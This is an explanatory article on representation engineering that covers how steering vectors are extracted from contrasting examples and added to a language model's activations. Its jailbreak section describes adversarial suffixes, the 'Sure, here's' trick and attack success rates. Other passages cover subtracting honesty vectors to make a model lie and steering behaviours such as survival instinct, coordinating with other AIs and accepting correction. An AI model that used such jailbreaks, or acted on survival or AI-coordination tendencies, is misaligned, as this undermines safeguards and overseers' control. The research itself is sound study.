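# Representation engineering for aligning language models: contrastive directions, steering vectors and their measured effects

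## What representation engineering is and where it came from

Representation engineering is a family of methods for reading and changing what a language model does through its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. To change the model's behavior, researchers edit these activations and leave the prompt and the trained model as they are. For example, in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), Turner, Thiergart and colleagues gave a model the opening words "I hate you because", and it continued, "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen." They then subtracted the model's activations on the word "Hate" from its activations on the word "Love" and added the difference to the activations while the model processed the same opening words. The continuation became "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever."

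Both runs used the same prompt and the same weights, the numbers set by training. The only change in the second run was the added difference, which researchers call a steering vector. Much of the literature calls the whole approach "activation steering" or "activation engineering". In *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 130 papers and counted over 100 published in the preceding year.

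### Activations as points in a space

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From a sequence of tokens it computes a probability for every possible next token; the software picks one, appends it, and the computation starts again. The models that researchers steer are nearly all transformers, which do this in a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96). The transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. Each layer then does two things. Its attention part brings in information from other tokens in the text, and its feed-forward part transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each adds its result to what was there before:

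vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + feed-forward output

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added so far, and a contribution stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. Steering is possible because a vector that a researcher adds at layer 10 reaches the later layers in the same way as a layer's own output. After the last layer, the model converts the total into probabilities for the next token.

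The residual stream vector for each token has 768 numbers in the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, 1,600 in GPT-2-XL, and can have tens of thousands in large models. One can treat each vector as a point in a space with that many dimensions, and the geometry of two or three dimensions carries over. Single coordinates have no special status in the residual stream because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the entire space and the layers' matrices to match without changing the model's behaviour. Researchers therefore look for meaning in directions rather than individual numbers.

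The dot product measures how much of a direction an activation contains. It multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. In two dimensions, for example, the direction v = (0.6, 0.8) has length 1, and its dot product with the activation (3, 4) is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. For the activation (5, 0) the dot product is 3, and for (−4, 3), which is at right angles to v, it is 0. Adding 2v to (5, 0) gives (6.2, 1.6), which raises the dot product from 3 to 5 and leaves the part of the activation at right angles to v unchanged. Steering is the same addition in a few thousand dimensions. Only experiments can show how the model's later layers respond to the shifted activation.

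### Alignment and the two usual tools

Alignment here means getting a model to behave as its developers and users intend, for instance by giving true answers or refusing to help with serious crimes. The two standard methods are writing instructions into the prompt and fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on examples so that its weights change. In the best-known kind of fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers, and training adjusts the weights to make the kinds of answers they preferred more likely.

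In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) object that training on feedback takes a lot of annotation and computing, and that it rewards pleasing the annotator, so some form of deception could turn out to be the best strategy. Turner and colleagues make a more speculative case against relying on prompts. A model that has learned to imitate eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians may contain mechanisms for both eloquence and mathematics, but there may be no prompt that brings out eloquent mathematics, because no text in its training combined the two. Adding vectors to the model's activations might switch on both. These are reasons to try activation editing, not evidence that it works. The first objection is also weaker than it seems, because the truthfulness directions in *Inference-Time Intervention* came from labelled answers too, though only a few hundred of them.

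An operator can switch a steering vector on for one request and off for the next, or adjust its strength, without retraining the model. But this requires access to the model's internals, which ordinary users of a hosted chatbot don't have. Representation engineering also overlaps with fine-tuning. Li and colleagues show that their constant shift can be folded into the model's bias terms, numbers that a layer already adds to its output, which produces a model with slightly different weights. Wehner and colleagues also count methods that modify weights as representation engineering if they target the model's representation of a concept.

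### From word arithmetic to steering vectors

The idea that the difference between two vectors can represent a meaning predates the transformer. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013), Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues at Google trained models that assign each word one fixed vector, and tested the vectors with arithmetic. King minus Man plus Woman is nearest to Queen, and biggest minus big plus small should be nearest to smallest. On nearly 20,000 such questions, one model found exactly the right word for 55 per cent of the questions about meaning and 59 per cent of those about grammar. The search for the nearest word excluded the words in the question.

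Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, used the same geometry to study stereotypes. They took 300-dimensional word vectors trained on Google News and scored occupations along the direction from "he" to "she". Homemaker, nurse and receptionist were at the "she" end, and maestro, skipper and protege were at the "he" end. To reduce the bias, they removed the gender component from words that ought to be neutral, so that "nurse" would be equally far from "he" and "she", but kept it in words such as "queen". Scoring along a direction and removing a direction are now standard operations on language models.

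A word vector is the same in every sentence, whereas a transformer's activations depend on all the text so far. In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) extended the idea from word vectors to these activations. They kept GPT-2's weights fixed, chose a target sentence, and used gradient descent (repeated small corrections) to find a vector that would make the model produce that sentence when added to its hidden states. Vectors added at layer 6 or 7 of the 12 layers reproduced the target almost perfectly, scoring 100 on BLEU, which measures overlap with the target on a scale up to 100. The score fell to 34 when the vectors were added to the initial token vectors and to 7 when they were added just before the output.

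Subramani and colleagues had to search for a separate vector to reproduce each sentence, which limited the vectors' practical use. They also averaged the vectors of 100 positive and 100 negative restaurant reviews separately, then subtracted the negative average from the positive one. Adding 1.5 times this difference to the vector for "the desserts were very bland" produced "the desserts were very tasty". Subtracting the same multiple from the vector for a compliment about the taste produced repeated words about bitterness, which showed that a change large enough to alter the content could also damage the prose.

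In 2023 two groups independently computed their vectors directly from contrasting examples instead of searching for them. Turner and colleagues needed as little as one pair of prompts. When they added a vector for weddings at the best layer of GPT-2-XL, more than 90 per cent of continuations contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2 per cent without it. However, steering a model towards a topic is easy, and counting related words is a weak test of it.

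Li and colleagues tried to make language models more truthful, using TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions written to invite common misconceptions. They found that a simple classifier using LLaMA-7B's activations could tell true answers from false ones about 40 percentage points more accurately than the model answered the questions. They then shifted the activations of selected attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of a layer, towards the true side. For Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions, a score that multiplies truthfulness by informativeness rose from 32.5 to 65.1 per cent. The score includes informativeness because a model can be perfectly truthful by answering "I have no comment" to everything, and stronger shifts did produce more such answers. The directions also came from other questions in the same benchmark. When the researchers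 applied them unchanged to three different question sets, LLaMA-7B gained between 1.5 and 4.7 points.

### Reading and control

The field got its name in October 2023, when Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) grouped previously scattered techniques together in *Representation Engineering* and applied them to honesty, power-seeking, emotion and bias, among other topics. They call the approach "top-down", drawing on Barack and Krakauer's distinction between two views in neuroscience of how brains produce thought. The Sherringtonian view explains thought through specific neurons and the circuits that connect them, whereas the Hopfieldian view explains it through movements in representational spaces that whole populations of neurons implement, so the identity of particular neurons matters much less.

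Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a network piece by piece, corresponds to the first view. Zou and colleagues argue that it takes too much manual labour and may never explain everything, since some networks keep working after researchers delete entire layers. They propose starting with the pattern of activity that accompanies a concept such as honesty, and studying the connections that produce it later.

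They divide the work into reading and control. Reading means finding a direction that tracks a concept, called a reading vector, and scoring new activations by their dot product with it. Control means changing the activations and observing the effect on the output. In one example, their model correctly named Mount Everest as the highest mountain, but gave a false answer when they subtracted the honesty vectors from its activations. Adding the vectors made the model give a true answer even when it was prompted to lie.

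A direction that detects a concept in a model's activations may not control the model's behaviour. Zou and colleagues found that the direction that most accurately classified how pleasant or unpleasant a described situation was had little or no effect on the model's text when they added or subtracted it. They found a similar gap for truthfulness. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2-Chat correctly answered 31 per cent of the multiple-choice questions in TruthfulQA. Choosing answers by a reading of its activations raised this to between 55 and 59 per cent, but adding a reading vector and using the model's own answers gave only 34 per cent. A variant that computes a new vector for each input, and so needs more computation, reached 48 per cent. Zou and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers check more than whether a direction correlates with a concept. Researchers should also shift activations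 along it to see whether behaviour follows, remove it to see whether performance drops, and restore it to see whether performance recovers.

The labels on these vectors may not describe exactly what they capture. Zou and colleagues define honesty as agreement between what a model asserts and what it believes, but they obtained the direction by comparing activations when the model was instructed to be honest with activations when it was instructed to be dishonest. The direction therefore captures whatever separates those two conditions. Their lie detector, built from the same vectors, also activated on passages where the model was only discussing what would happen if it lied.

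### Jailbreaks and attack success rate

Much of the later evidence concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a chat model comply with harmful requests it was trained to refuse. Some are as simple as an instruction to begin the answer with "Sure, here's". Others are found by automated search. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), which Zou also co-wrote, describes strings of near-gibberish that work when appended to many different requests and that also work on models not used in the search.

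Researchers usually measure an attack by its success rate, the share of harmful requests on which it gets the model to comply. When Zou and colleagues added one of these strings to harmful instructions, the chat model Vicuna-13B refused 16 per cent of them, an attack success rate of 84 per cent. A reading vector for harmfulness still distinguished harmful instructions from harmless ones more than 90 per cent of the time. The model's activations thus contained information about harmfulness even though it usually complied, which gave researchers reason to hope that control methods could use that information.

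An attack success rate depends on who or what judges whether the model complied, so rates from papers with different judges are not comparable. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) uses the common rule of the time, which counts an attack as successful if the answer contains none of a set of strings such as "I'm sorry", "I cannot" or "illegal". This rule counts a page of nonsense as a successful attack, and a working recipe that happens to include the word "illegal" as a refusal. The first error matters particularly for steering, which can garble a model's output.

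### The linear representation hypothesis

Representation engineering rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that models represent high-level concepts as directions in activation space, with the length along a direction giving the strength of the concept. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, credit Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, with popularizing the term. By the survey's count, 5 papers had used the phrase by the end of 2022 and 612 by December 2025. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) gives the hypothesis as a common motivation for steering.

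In the notation of *Toy Models of Superposition*, each feature of the input (that it concerns weddings, say, or that it is in French) has its own direction W₁, W₂ and so on, and is present with some strength x₁, x₂ and so on. The activation is then the sum

x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

The hypothesis requires only that the model store the result linearly. Working out whether a passage is about weddings may still take a complicated computation over many layers. Elhage and colleagues give a reason to expect linear storage. Each layer begins with a linear operation on its input, so it can pick out a feature stored along a direction in one step, but would need more steps for a feature stored in another form.

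Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, in which only some are. They also describe a formulation in which measuring a concept with a linear classifier and changing it by adding a vector are separate claims, similar to the division between reading and control. A steering experiment requires only that the concept in question has a direction at the layer where the researcher intervenes, and that the researcher has a way to find it, so it does not depend on the strong version.

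## How a direction is extracted from contrasting examples

To find a concept's direction, researchers usually run the language model on texts that differ in the concept, record its activations, and fit a simple model to the differences. Zou and colleagues describe this procedure as Linear Artificial Tomography (LAT), by analogy with brain scanning. Its three steps are designing the stimulus and task, collecting activations, and fitting a linear model. Most later methods follow these steps but change the details.

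### Designing the stimulus and task

The stimuli are short texts in which the concept is present to different degrees. Zou and colleagues put each one into a template that prompts the model to assess the concept. For truthfulness, the template tells the model to consider the amount of truthfulness in an answer, gives a question and an answer, and ends with "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is". The activations at the last word should already contain the assessment the model would use to finish the sentence, so it doesn't have to finish it. When Zou and colleagues left out the template and gave the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2-Chat only descriptions of situations, the resulting direction was much worse at identifying the happier of two situations.

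They use another template for functions, their term for things a model does, such as lying or seeking power. The model processes the same text under opposite instructions. To find the honesty direction, they told the model "Pretend you're an honest person making statements about the world" in one version and told it to pretend to be a dishonest person in the other. Both versions continued with the same true statement, presented as the model's own reply. Two such inputs, which differ only in whether they show the wanted or the unwanted behaviour, form a contrastive pair. Subtracting one input's activation from the other's should cancel most of what the two share, including the subject of the statement.

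Zou and colleagues typically use between 5 and 128 stimuli, which is very few for a space with thousands of dimensions. They report that a small fraction of runs perform much worse than average. In those runs, the random sample happened to vary in some superficial way, and the fitted direction captured that variation instead of the intended concept.

### Collecting the activations

A text of fifty tokens produces fifty activations at every layer, so the researcher must choose which to keep. For concepts, LAT by default keeps the activation at the last token of the template, where the model is about to generate its assessment. For functions, it keeps the activation at every token of the reply, because a function such as honesty applies throughout the reply.

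For concepts, activations can also be read at the token that names the concept, where the reading can be less affected by misleading prompts. Zou and colleagues tested this by adding a remark to the prompt in which the user suggested a random answer. When the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2-Chat's activations were used to identify the happier of two situations, accuracy fell from 79 to 68 per cent for readings at the last token, but only from 77 to 75 per cent for readings at the word "happiness".

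A position that is good for reading a concept may not yield good steering vectors. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) kept the steering method fixed and changed only the texts and tokens that supplied the activations. They tested three chat models on four kinds of task: mentioning a given thing, adopting a style, refusing, and giving readable nonsense. An answer counted as a success only if it showed the target behaviour and was readable.

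Activations from the last token of an instruction, before any answer, gave an average success rate of 48 per cent. Averaging over the tokens of a finished answer gave 20 per cent, even though that text contained the behaviour. Ye and colleagues conclude that the useful activations are those that reflect what the model is about to do. When the text contained both the instruction and the answer, averaging over all the tokens gave 43 per cent, while the last token alone gave 25 per cent. These are the best scores over many layers and strengths, so they measure what each source can achieve after tuning.

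### Four ways to calculate the vector

For pair number i, let hᵢ⁺ be the activation on the wanted example and hᵢ⁻ the activation on the unwanted one, both at the same layer. Their difference is dᵢ = hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻. The simplest estimator uses a single pair:

v = h⁺ − h⁻

This is how Turner and colleagues obtained their vector from "Love" and "Hate". Anything else that differs between the two prompts also enters the vector. With N pairs, one can take the average, which researchers call the difference in means:

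v = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dN) / N

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes contrastive activation addition (CAA), a widely used version of this recipe, as extending the single-pair method to many pairs. Averaging the differences within pairs gives the same vector as subtracting the average unwanted activation from the average wanted one, so the calculation doesn't require matched pairs. According to Wehner and colleagues, matched pairs still isolate the concept better, and larger sets of examples give better vectors than a single pair.

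LAT mostly uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most. Applied to the differences without any further adjustment, it gives

v = the vector u of length 1 for which (u·d₁)² + (u·d₂)² + … + (u·dN)² is largest

The fourth estimator trains a linear probe, a classifier that predicts from an activation h whether it came from a wanted example. In logistic regression, the usual choice, the predicted probability is

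P(wanted) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training adjusts the weights w and the number b until the predictions fit the labels, and the steering vector is v = w.

A two-dimensional example shows how the mean difference and the principal component relate. Suppose the wanted activations are (3, 1), (4, 3) and (5, 2), and their unwanted partners are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (2, 2). The differences are (2, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 0), and their mean is (2.33, 0.33). To find the principal component, one sums the squares and products of the differences' coordinates, which gives 17 for the first coordinate squared, 1 for the second squared and 2 for their product. These sums form the matrix with rows (17, 2) and (2, 1), whose leading eigenvector is about (0.99, 0.12). It points 7 degrees above the horizontal axis and the mean difference points 8 degrees above it, so the two directions are nearly the same. Their lengths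 differ because PCA returns a vector of length 1, which discards the size of the shift.

### Why the signs alternate

This agreement disappears with standard PCA, which first subtracts the average from the data. This step, called centring, is useful for describing variation, but here it removes the average difference, which is what the researcher is looking for. In the example, centring leaves (−0.33, −0.33), (−0.33, 0.67) and (0.67, −0.33). Their first principal component, (0.71, −0.71), describes how the pairs differ from one another and is 53 degrees away from the mean difference.

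For functions, Zou and colleagues multiply every second difference by −1 before the analysis. They don't explain this step, but it keeps centring from removing the shared difference. Half the differences now point the opposite way, so their average is close to zero and centring removes little. The shared difference becomes the largest source of variation. With only three pairs, the differences don't fully cancel, but reversing the second one in the example still gives (0.98, 0.21), 4 degrees from the mean difference. For concepts, they often pair stimuli at random, so the order within each pair varies by chance, which has much the same effect.

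*EasySteer* (2025), which describes a software framework for steering, includes a variant that subtracts each pair's midpoint from both activations. Each pair then contributes dᵢ/2 and −dᵢ/2, where dᵢ is the difference between its two activations, so the centered activations average to zero.

Without such a correction, the error is easy to miss because the software still returns a plausible vector. *Two bugs in repeng*, by the developer bamdad, reports a case from an open-source steering library. The wanted prompt was always "Tell me about oceans.", while the unwanted prompts used a list of other words. Centring removed everything about oceans, and the resulting direction matched the first principal component of the unwanted prompts alone at every layer. Vectors extracted this way from two halves of the data had a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.4 (1 means the same direction), compared with about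 0.98 for the difference in means.

PCA also doesn't determine the direction's sign, because v and −v describe the same line. LAT and *EasySteer* choose the sign that gives the wanted examples higher scores. LAT therefore needs some labels for this step, although Zou and colleagues describe it as unsupervised. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that a vector can point towards the wanted examples and still push the model's behaviour away from them. The sign therefore also needs to be tested by steering the model and observing its behaviour.

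### Vectors trained on the model's output

The four estimators use only recorded activations, so nothing in the calculation tests whether adding the vector changes the output. Another approach is to search for a vector by its effect, as Subramani and colleagues did for individual sentences. Wehner and colleagues describe the general form:

v = the vector that minimizes L(output of the model when v is added to its activations)

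The loss, L, is a number that is low when the output is close to what the researcher wants. The researcher starts with some vector, runs the model with it added, and calculates how a small change in each entry would affect the loss. Gradient descent then adjusts the vector slightly to lower the loss, and the process repeats.

The simplest loss rewards a high probability for a desired answer. Others reward a larger gap between the probabilities of a desired and an undesired answer, or use a language model to judge whether the output fits the concept. Some researchers also penalize changes to the model's other predictions, to limit side effects.

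A vector trained for one input may not work on others, a problem with Subramani and colleagues' vectors. Researchers have since averaged vectors trained on different inputs, or trained a single vector on many inputs at once. Training takes more compute than subtracting averages, but on at least one benchmark it has brought steering closer to the effect of a prompt. There is also less reason to interpret a trained vector as the model's own representation of a concept, because training can produce any change to the activations that improves the output.

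### Which estimator steers best

Zou and colleagues compared five ways of finding a direction for utility, meaning how pleasant a situation is for the person in it. They used LLaMA-2-Chat-13B and pairs of scenarios from ETHICS, a dataset of moral judgements. The candidates were the difference between the model's representations of the words "Love" and "Hate", PCA, the difference between two clusters found without labels, the difference in means, and the weights of a logistic regression.

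Zou and colleagues tested each direction in three ways. The prediction test measured how accurately it identified the more pleasant scenario in unseen pairs. For the manipulation test, they cut 250 scenarios off in the middle and had the model continue each one twice, once with the vector added and once with it subtracted. A separate sentiment classifier then judged whether the continuation with the vector added was more positive. For the removal test, they deleted the part of each activation that lay along the direction and measured how far accuracy fell. A large drop suggests that the direction held information that the rest of the activation couldn't replace.

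Logistic regression produced the direction mentioned earlier, which predicted best but hardly changed the text. The direction from a single pair of words did well on prediction and manipulation, but removing it caused no noticeable loss of accuracy. PCA and clustering had substantial effects in all three tests, and the difference in means did best overall. These results cover one concept in one model, and a sentiment classifier measures utility only roughly.

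A classifier can predict well and steer badly because it has a different aim. Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, relate the difference in means to Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical formula for the direction that best separates two groups:

w ∝ S⁻¹(average wanted activation − average unwanted activation)

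The matrix S describes the scatter within the groups. If the scatter is the same in every direction, Fisher's direction is the difference in means. Otherwise it tilts away from directions in which the groups are noisy. In the two-dimensional example, the coordinates tend to rise and fall together within each group. Subtracting some of the second from the first cancels part of this noise, and Fisher's direction is (0.88, −0.47). It separates the groups cleanly, but adding it to an unwanted activation lowers the second coordinate, which is slightly higher on average in the wanted examples. The direction found by logistic regression can tilt in the same way, which may explain the utility result, although Zou and colleagues didn't test this.

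Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, made a broader comparison and gave a mathematical argument for the difference in means. They looked for the constant shift that brings unwanted activations as close as possible to their wanted partners, measured by the average of

‖h⁺ − (h⁻ + v)‖²

The shift that minimizes this is the average of h⁺ − h⁻, because the mean of any set of vectors is the point with the smallest average squared distance to them. This supports the difference in means if the goal is to match activations, but it doesn't show that the model's output will change as intended. Im and Li tested that on seven behaviours using a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model. They applied every vector at layer 13 and chose its strength on separate validation questions. The scores below are the average probability, in per cent, that the steered model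 gave to the target answer in two-choice questions.

| Behaviour | Difference in means | PCA of differences | Classifier weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 69 | 47 | 42 |
| Accepting correction | 86 | 64 | 79 |
| One-boxing (a choice in a decision puzzle) | 65 | 51 | 54 |
| Refusal | 88 | 64 | 79 |
| Claiming self-awareness | 65 | 36 | 40 |
| Survival instinct | 62 | 55 | 43 |
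| Seeking wealth | 64 | 54 | 56 |

The difference in means performed best on every behaviour. But when the model wrote free answers and GPT-4 rated them on a ten-point scale, the difference in means had the largest effect on only four behaviours. The classifier had the largest effect on the other three, in one case by 7.6 points to 2.3.

Centring may also partly explain PCA's poor results. Im and Li take the principal component of the differences without alternating their signs, and they point out that it is undefined when all the differences are equal, which is true only after centring. They also found that wanted and unwanted activations separated almost at right angles to the PCA vector, as expected if centring had removed the shared difference. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, later tested a related method that kept the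 shared difference, and it scored much closer to the difference in means. On Gemma-2-9B it scored 75.8 against 77.2 for personality traits, and 78.4 against 78.9 for emotions.

Im and Li also found that, on questions where the model already preferred the target answer, adding the difference in means lowered that answer's probability by 7 to 53 percentage points, while adding the classifier vector raised it by 1 to 12. The difference in means is the shift from unwanted activations to wanted ones, which is unnecessary for an activation already on the wanted side.

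A difference in means can also miss a concept altogether. Suppose wanted texts put the activation at +1 or −1 along some direction, equally often, and unwanted texts always put it at 0. Both averages are 0, so the difference in means contains nothing along that direction. Pham and colleagues address this by multiplying activations by a large random matrix and passing the result through a function that bends at zero. The two averages differ in this new space, so the researchers add the difference in means there and map the result back. Their proof that this recovers extra information assumes a simplified model with normally distributed features, and its guarantee weakens as the ordinary difference in means grows.

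Across 50 behaviours, *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship between steering success and the size of the gap between wanted and unwanted activations, so researchers can't use the gap to predict whether a vector will work.

### When pairs differ in more than the target

Adding more pairs removes random differences but not systematic ones. Suppose each difference has the form

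dᵢ = c + b + eᵢ

where c is the effect of the concept, b the effect of something else that always accompanies it, and eᵢ whatever is peculiar to that pair. As the number of pairs grows, the eᵢ average out and the difference in means approaches c + b. If refusals in the data are always short and apologetic, for example, and compliant answers long and cheerful, the vector for refusal will also contain length and tone.

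Even simple pairs can have this problem. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) illustrates free-form training data for sentiment by contrasting being happy because it is sunny with not being happy because it is raining. These sentences also differ in the weather and in the word "not". Researchers often prefer multiple-choice questions because they can construct both sides symmetrically. Usually, the two inputs contain the same question and end in different answer letters. But if the wanted answer is always A, the letter becomes part of b. Wehner and colleagues therefore recommend randomizing the order of the answers so that the letter's effect averages out.

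In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built steering vectors from questions in which A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected. The questions came from NormBank, a dataset that labels behaviour in given settings with those three categories. With the original letters, steering raised the target answer's score, its log-likelihood relative to the alternative, by 4.63. When the letters were reassigned so that A meant expected, B taboo and C normal, the same vectors still raised the score of the target's old letter by 3.00, but the score for the target's meaning fell by 0.33.

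Averaged over four chat models, the letter had a stronger effect than the meaning under all five reassignments. The letter's component made up 15 per cent of the vector's squared length but produced 96 per cent of the effect. On Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of judgements about everyday actions, the vectors followed the meaning more than the letter, so the size of the problem depends on the task.

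The probabilities a model assigns to answers can also be a confound. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* that vectors made from correct and wrong answers can track which answer the model already assigns a higher probability.

Comparing a vector with one built for a rival target can reveal such problems. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) proposes building both vectors from the same data with the same method and scoring every response for both targets. A vector is specific to the extent that it raises its own target's score more than the rival's. According to the title, vectors for competing ethical frameworks were interchangeable, so a test that scored only the intended framework could have counted them as successes.

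### Removing the confounds afterwards

Xenos and colleagues try to filter confounds out of a vector by using examples of many concepts at once. They calculate the average activation for each concept and then the average of those averages, m. For the target concept, the starting vector is its average minus m. They next look for directions along which the target's activations extend far from m while those of the other concepts stay close to it. For each concept c, a matrix S_c records how far its activations lie from m in every direction, and the method uses

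A = S_target − r × (average of S_c over the other concepts)

The number r sets the penalty on directions that other concepts share. The k leading eigenvectors of A are the directions with the best balance, and they span the contrastive covariance subspace. The final steering vector is the part of the starting vector that lies in this subspace. If all the concepts vary in topic or length, the subtraction should suppress those directions.

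To test this, Xenos and colleagues introduced a confound. For ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, they chose training examples so that about 90 per cent came from one cluster of topics. The unfiltered vector's score fell by 46 per cent, from 0.565 to 0.306, while the filtered vector's fell by 12 per cent, to 0.543. The unfiltered vector had a similarity of 0.85 to the topic direction, compared with 0.07 after filtering.

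In the main experiment, the method beat the six other steering methods tested on all four benchmarks in all three models. Part of this advantage came from choosing k and r separately for each concept. With both fixed, the method scored 76.5 on personality traits in Gemma-2-9B, slightly below the 77.2 for a plain difference in means. The method also needs examples of other concepts that share the confound, which a researcher with a single set of pairs won't have.

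### Building the contrasts automatically

Other researchers try to keep confounds out of the pairs, often by using language models to write many closely matched examples. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to supply 100 subjects for each concept and put them into a fixed sentence, producing pairs such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad", which differ in one word. This works for concepts that a single adjective can express. For tones such as expert or casual, *ORBIT* (2026) gives the model to be steered two opposite instructions and has it answer the same neutral questions under each, for up to 150 pairs per tone. The paired answers can differ in length and content as well as tone. Wehner and colleagues warn that generated examples can introduce the biases and errors of the model that wrote them.

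*AutoLexSteer* (Wang, Cowley and colleagues, 2026) automated both the writing and the checking of contrasting examples. Its vectors steer a model from one word towards a related one, such as from "treasury" to "bank". GPT-4o writes a list of guessing-game clues for each word. Both lists include clues that fit either word, such as "money" and "finance", and each adds clues that fit only one, such as "teller" for "bank" and "bonds" for "treasury". The shared clues are meant to keep the general subject the same in both lists.

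GPT-4o produces 500 pairs of lists for each pair of words, and four filters reduce them to about 130. The first removes lists that contain the answer or a near-synonym, and pairs whose lists differ in length by more than two tokens. The second uses GPT-4o to check whether the clues are valid and balanced. The third trains a probe on the activations of the model to be steered and drops pairs whose two lists the probe can't distinguish well enough. The last removes near-duplicates.

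Wang and colleagues tested the vectors for 15 target words on Llama-3.1-8B, using unfinished sentences and a judge that scored the shift towards the target word from 0 to 2, with 1 meaning a partial shift. Sentences that already called for the target word scored 1.28 on average. The vectors had little effect on unrelated sentences, as they should, with an average score of 0.18. Sentences that called for the original word were a harder test because the vector had to change the model's choice, and they averaged 0.66.

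## How the vector is applied to the hidden layers

Once researchers have a direction, they can add it to every activation, remove it, hold it at a fixed level or use it only in certain cases. In the formulas below, h is the activation at one layer for one token, h′ is the activation the model continues with, v is the direction scaled to length 1, and α is the coefficient that sets the strength. Each operation changes only the component of h along v, which is the dot product h·v.

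### Five ways to change an activation

Plain addition is the most common:

h′ = h + αv

It raises the component by α, whatever the input. A positive coefficient promotes the concept and a negative one suppresses it.

Zou and colleagues also use a piece-wise rule:

h′ = h + α sign(h·v) v

Here sign(h·v) is +1 if the activation's component along v is positive and −1 if it is negative, so the rule makes that component larger in magnitude without changing its sign. This is useful when the model already distinguishes two kinds of input and the researcher wants it to treat them more differently, such as by refusing harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.

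Projection removal deletes the component:

h′ = h − (h·v)v

If v doesn't have length 1, the subtracted term must be divided by ‖v‖². Removal is used in tests, and it also lets a researcher suppress a concept without choosing a coefficient.

Clamping sets the component to a chosen value c:

h′ = h + (c − h·v)v

Clamping sets the activation's component along the vector to a fixed value c, so every input has the concept at the same strength, even if the original activations differed widely. Projection removal is clamping with c = 0.

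Conditional steering acts only when a test is met:

h′ = h + αv if w·h > τ, and h′ = h otherwise

The test for whether to steer compares a reading along a direction w with a threshold τ. This direction can differ from the steering vector, so a reading vector for harmful requests could switch on a steering vector for refusal. *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (Nelwan and Wicaksono, 2026) describes CAST, a 2025 method, as "apply-or-skip" control of this kind.

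Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8) and the coefficient is 2. The activations (−1, 2) and (−2, 0.5) then have components along v of −0.6 + 1.6 = 1.0 and −1.2 + 0.4 = −0.8. Addition adds (1.2, 1.6) to both activations, while the piece-wise rule adds it to the first and subtracts it from the second. The test in the last row of the table is met when the component is negative, as it is for the second activation.

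| Operation | (−1, 2) becomes | Component | (−2, 0.5) becomes | Component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, 2) | 1.0 | (−2, 0.5) | −0.8 |
| Addition | (0.2, 3.6) | 3.0 | (−0.8, 2.1) | 1.2 |
| Piece-wise rule | (0.2, 3.6) | 3.0 | (−3.2, −1.1) | −2.8 |
| Projection removal | (−1.6, 1.2) | 0 | (−1.52, 1.14) | 0 |
| Clamping to 2 | (−0.4, 2.8) | 2.0 | (−0.32, 2.74) | 2.0 |
| Conditional addition | (−1, 2) | 1.0 | (−0.8, 2.1) | 1.2 |

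Addition shifts both activations by the same amount, so the gap between their components along v stays at 1.8. The piece-wise rule widens the gap to 5.8. Removal and clamping reduce it to zero, which deletes any information along v about how the two inputs differ.

Replacing v with −v reverses the effect of addition but doesn't change the piece-wise rule or removal, because v appears twice in each of their formulas and the signs cancel. The undetermined sign of a PCA direction therefore doesn't matter for these two operations, but the location of zero does. If every input had a component between 4 and 6 along v, the piece-wise rule would be the same as addition, and removal would set the component to zero, which never occurs in normal use. A researcher can avoid this by measuring the component relative to its average on ordinary inputs.

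In the last row of the table, conditional steering leaves one activation at 1.0 and pushes the other past it to 1.2, because the push has a fixed size. Projection-aware methods, which appeared in April 2026, instead calculate the push from the activation's position. They train a logistic regression to separate wanted from unwanted activations and edit only the tokens on the unwanted side of its boundary. One version moves the component to a target value, as clamping does. Another reflects it across the boundary. If the boundary is at τ along v, the reflection is

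h′ = h + 2(τ − h·v)v

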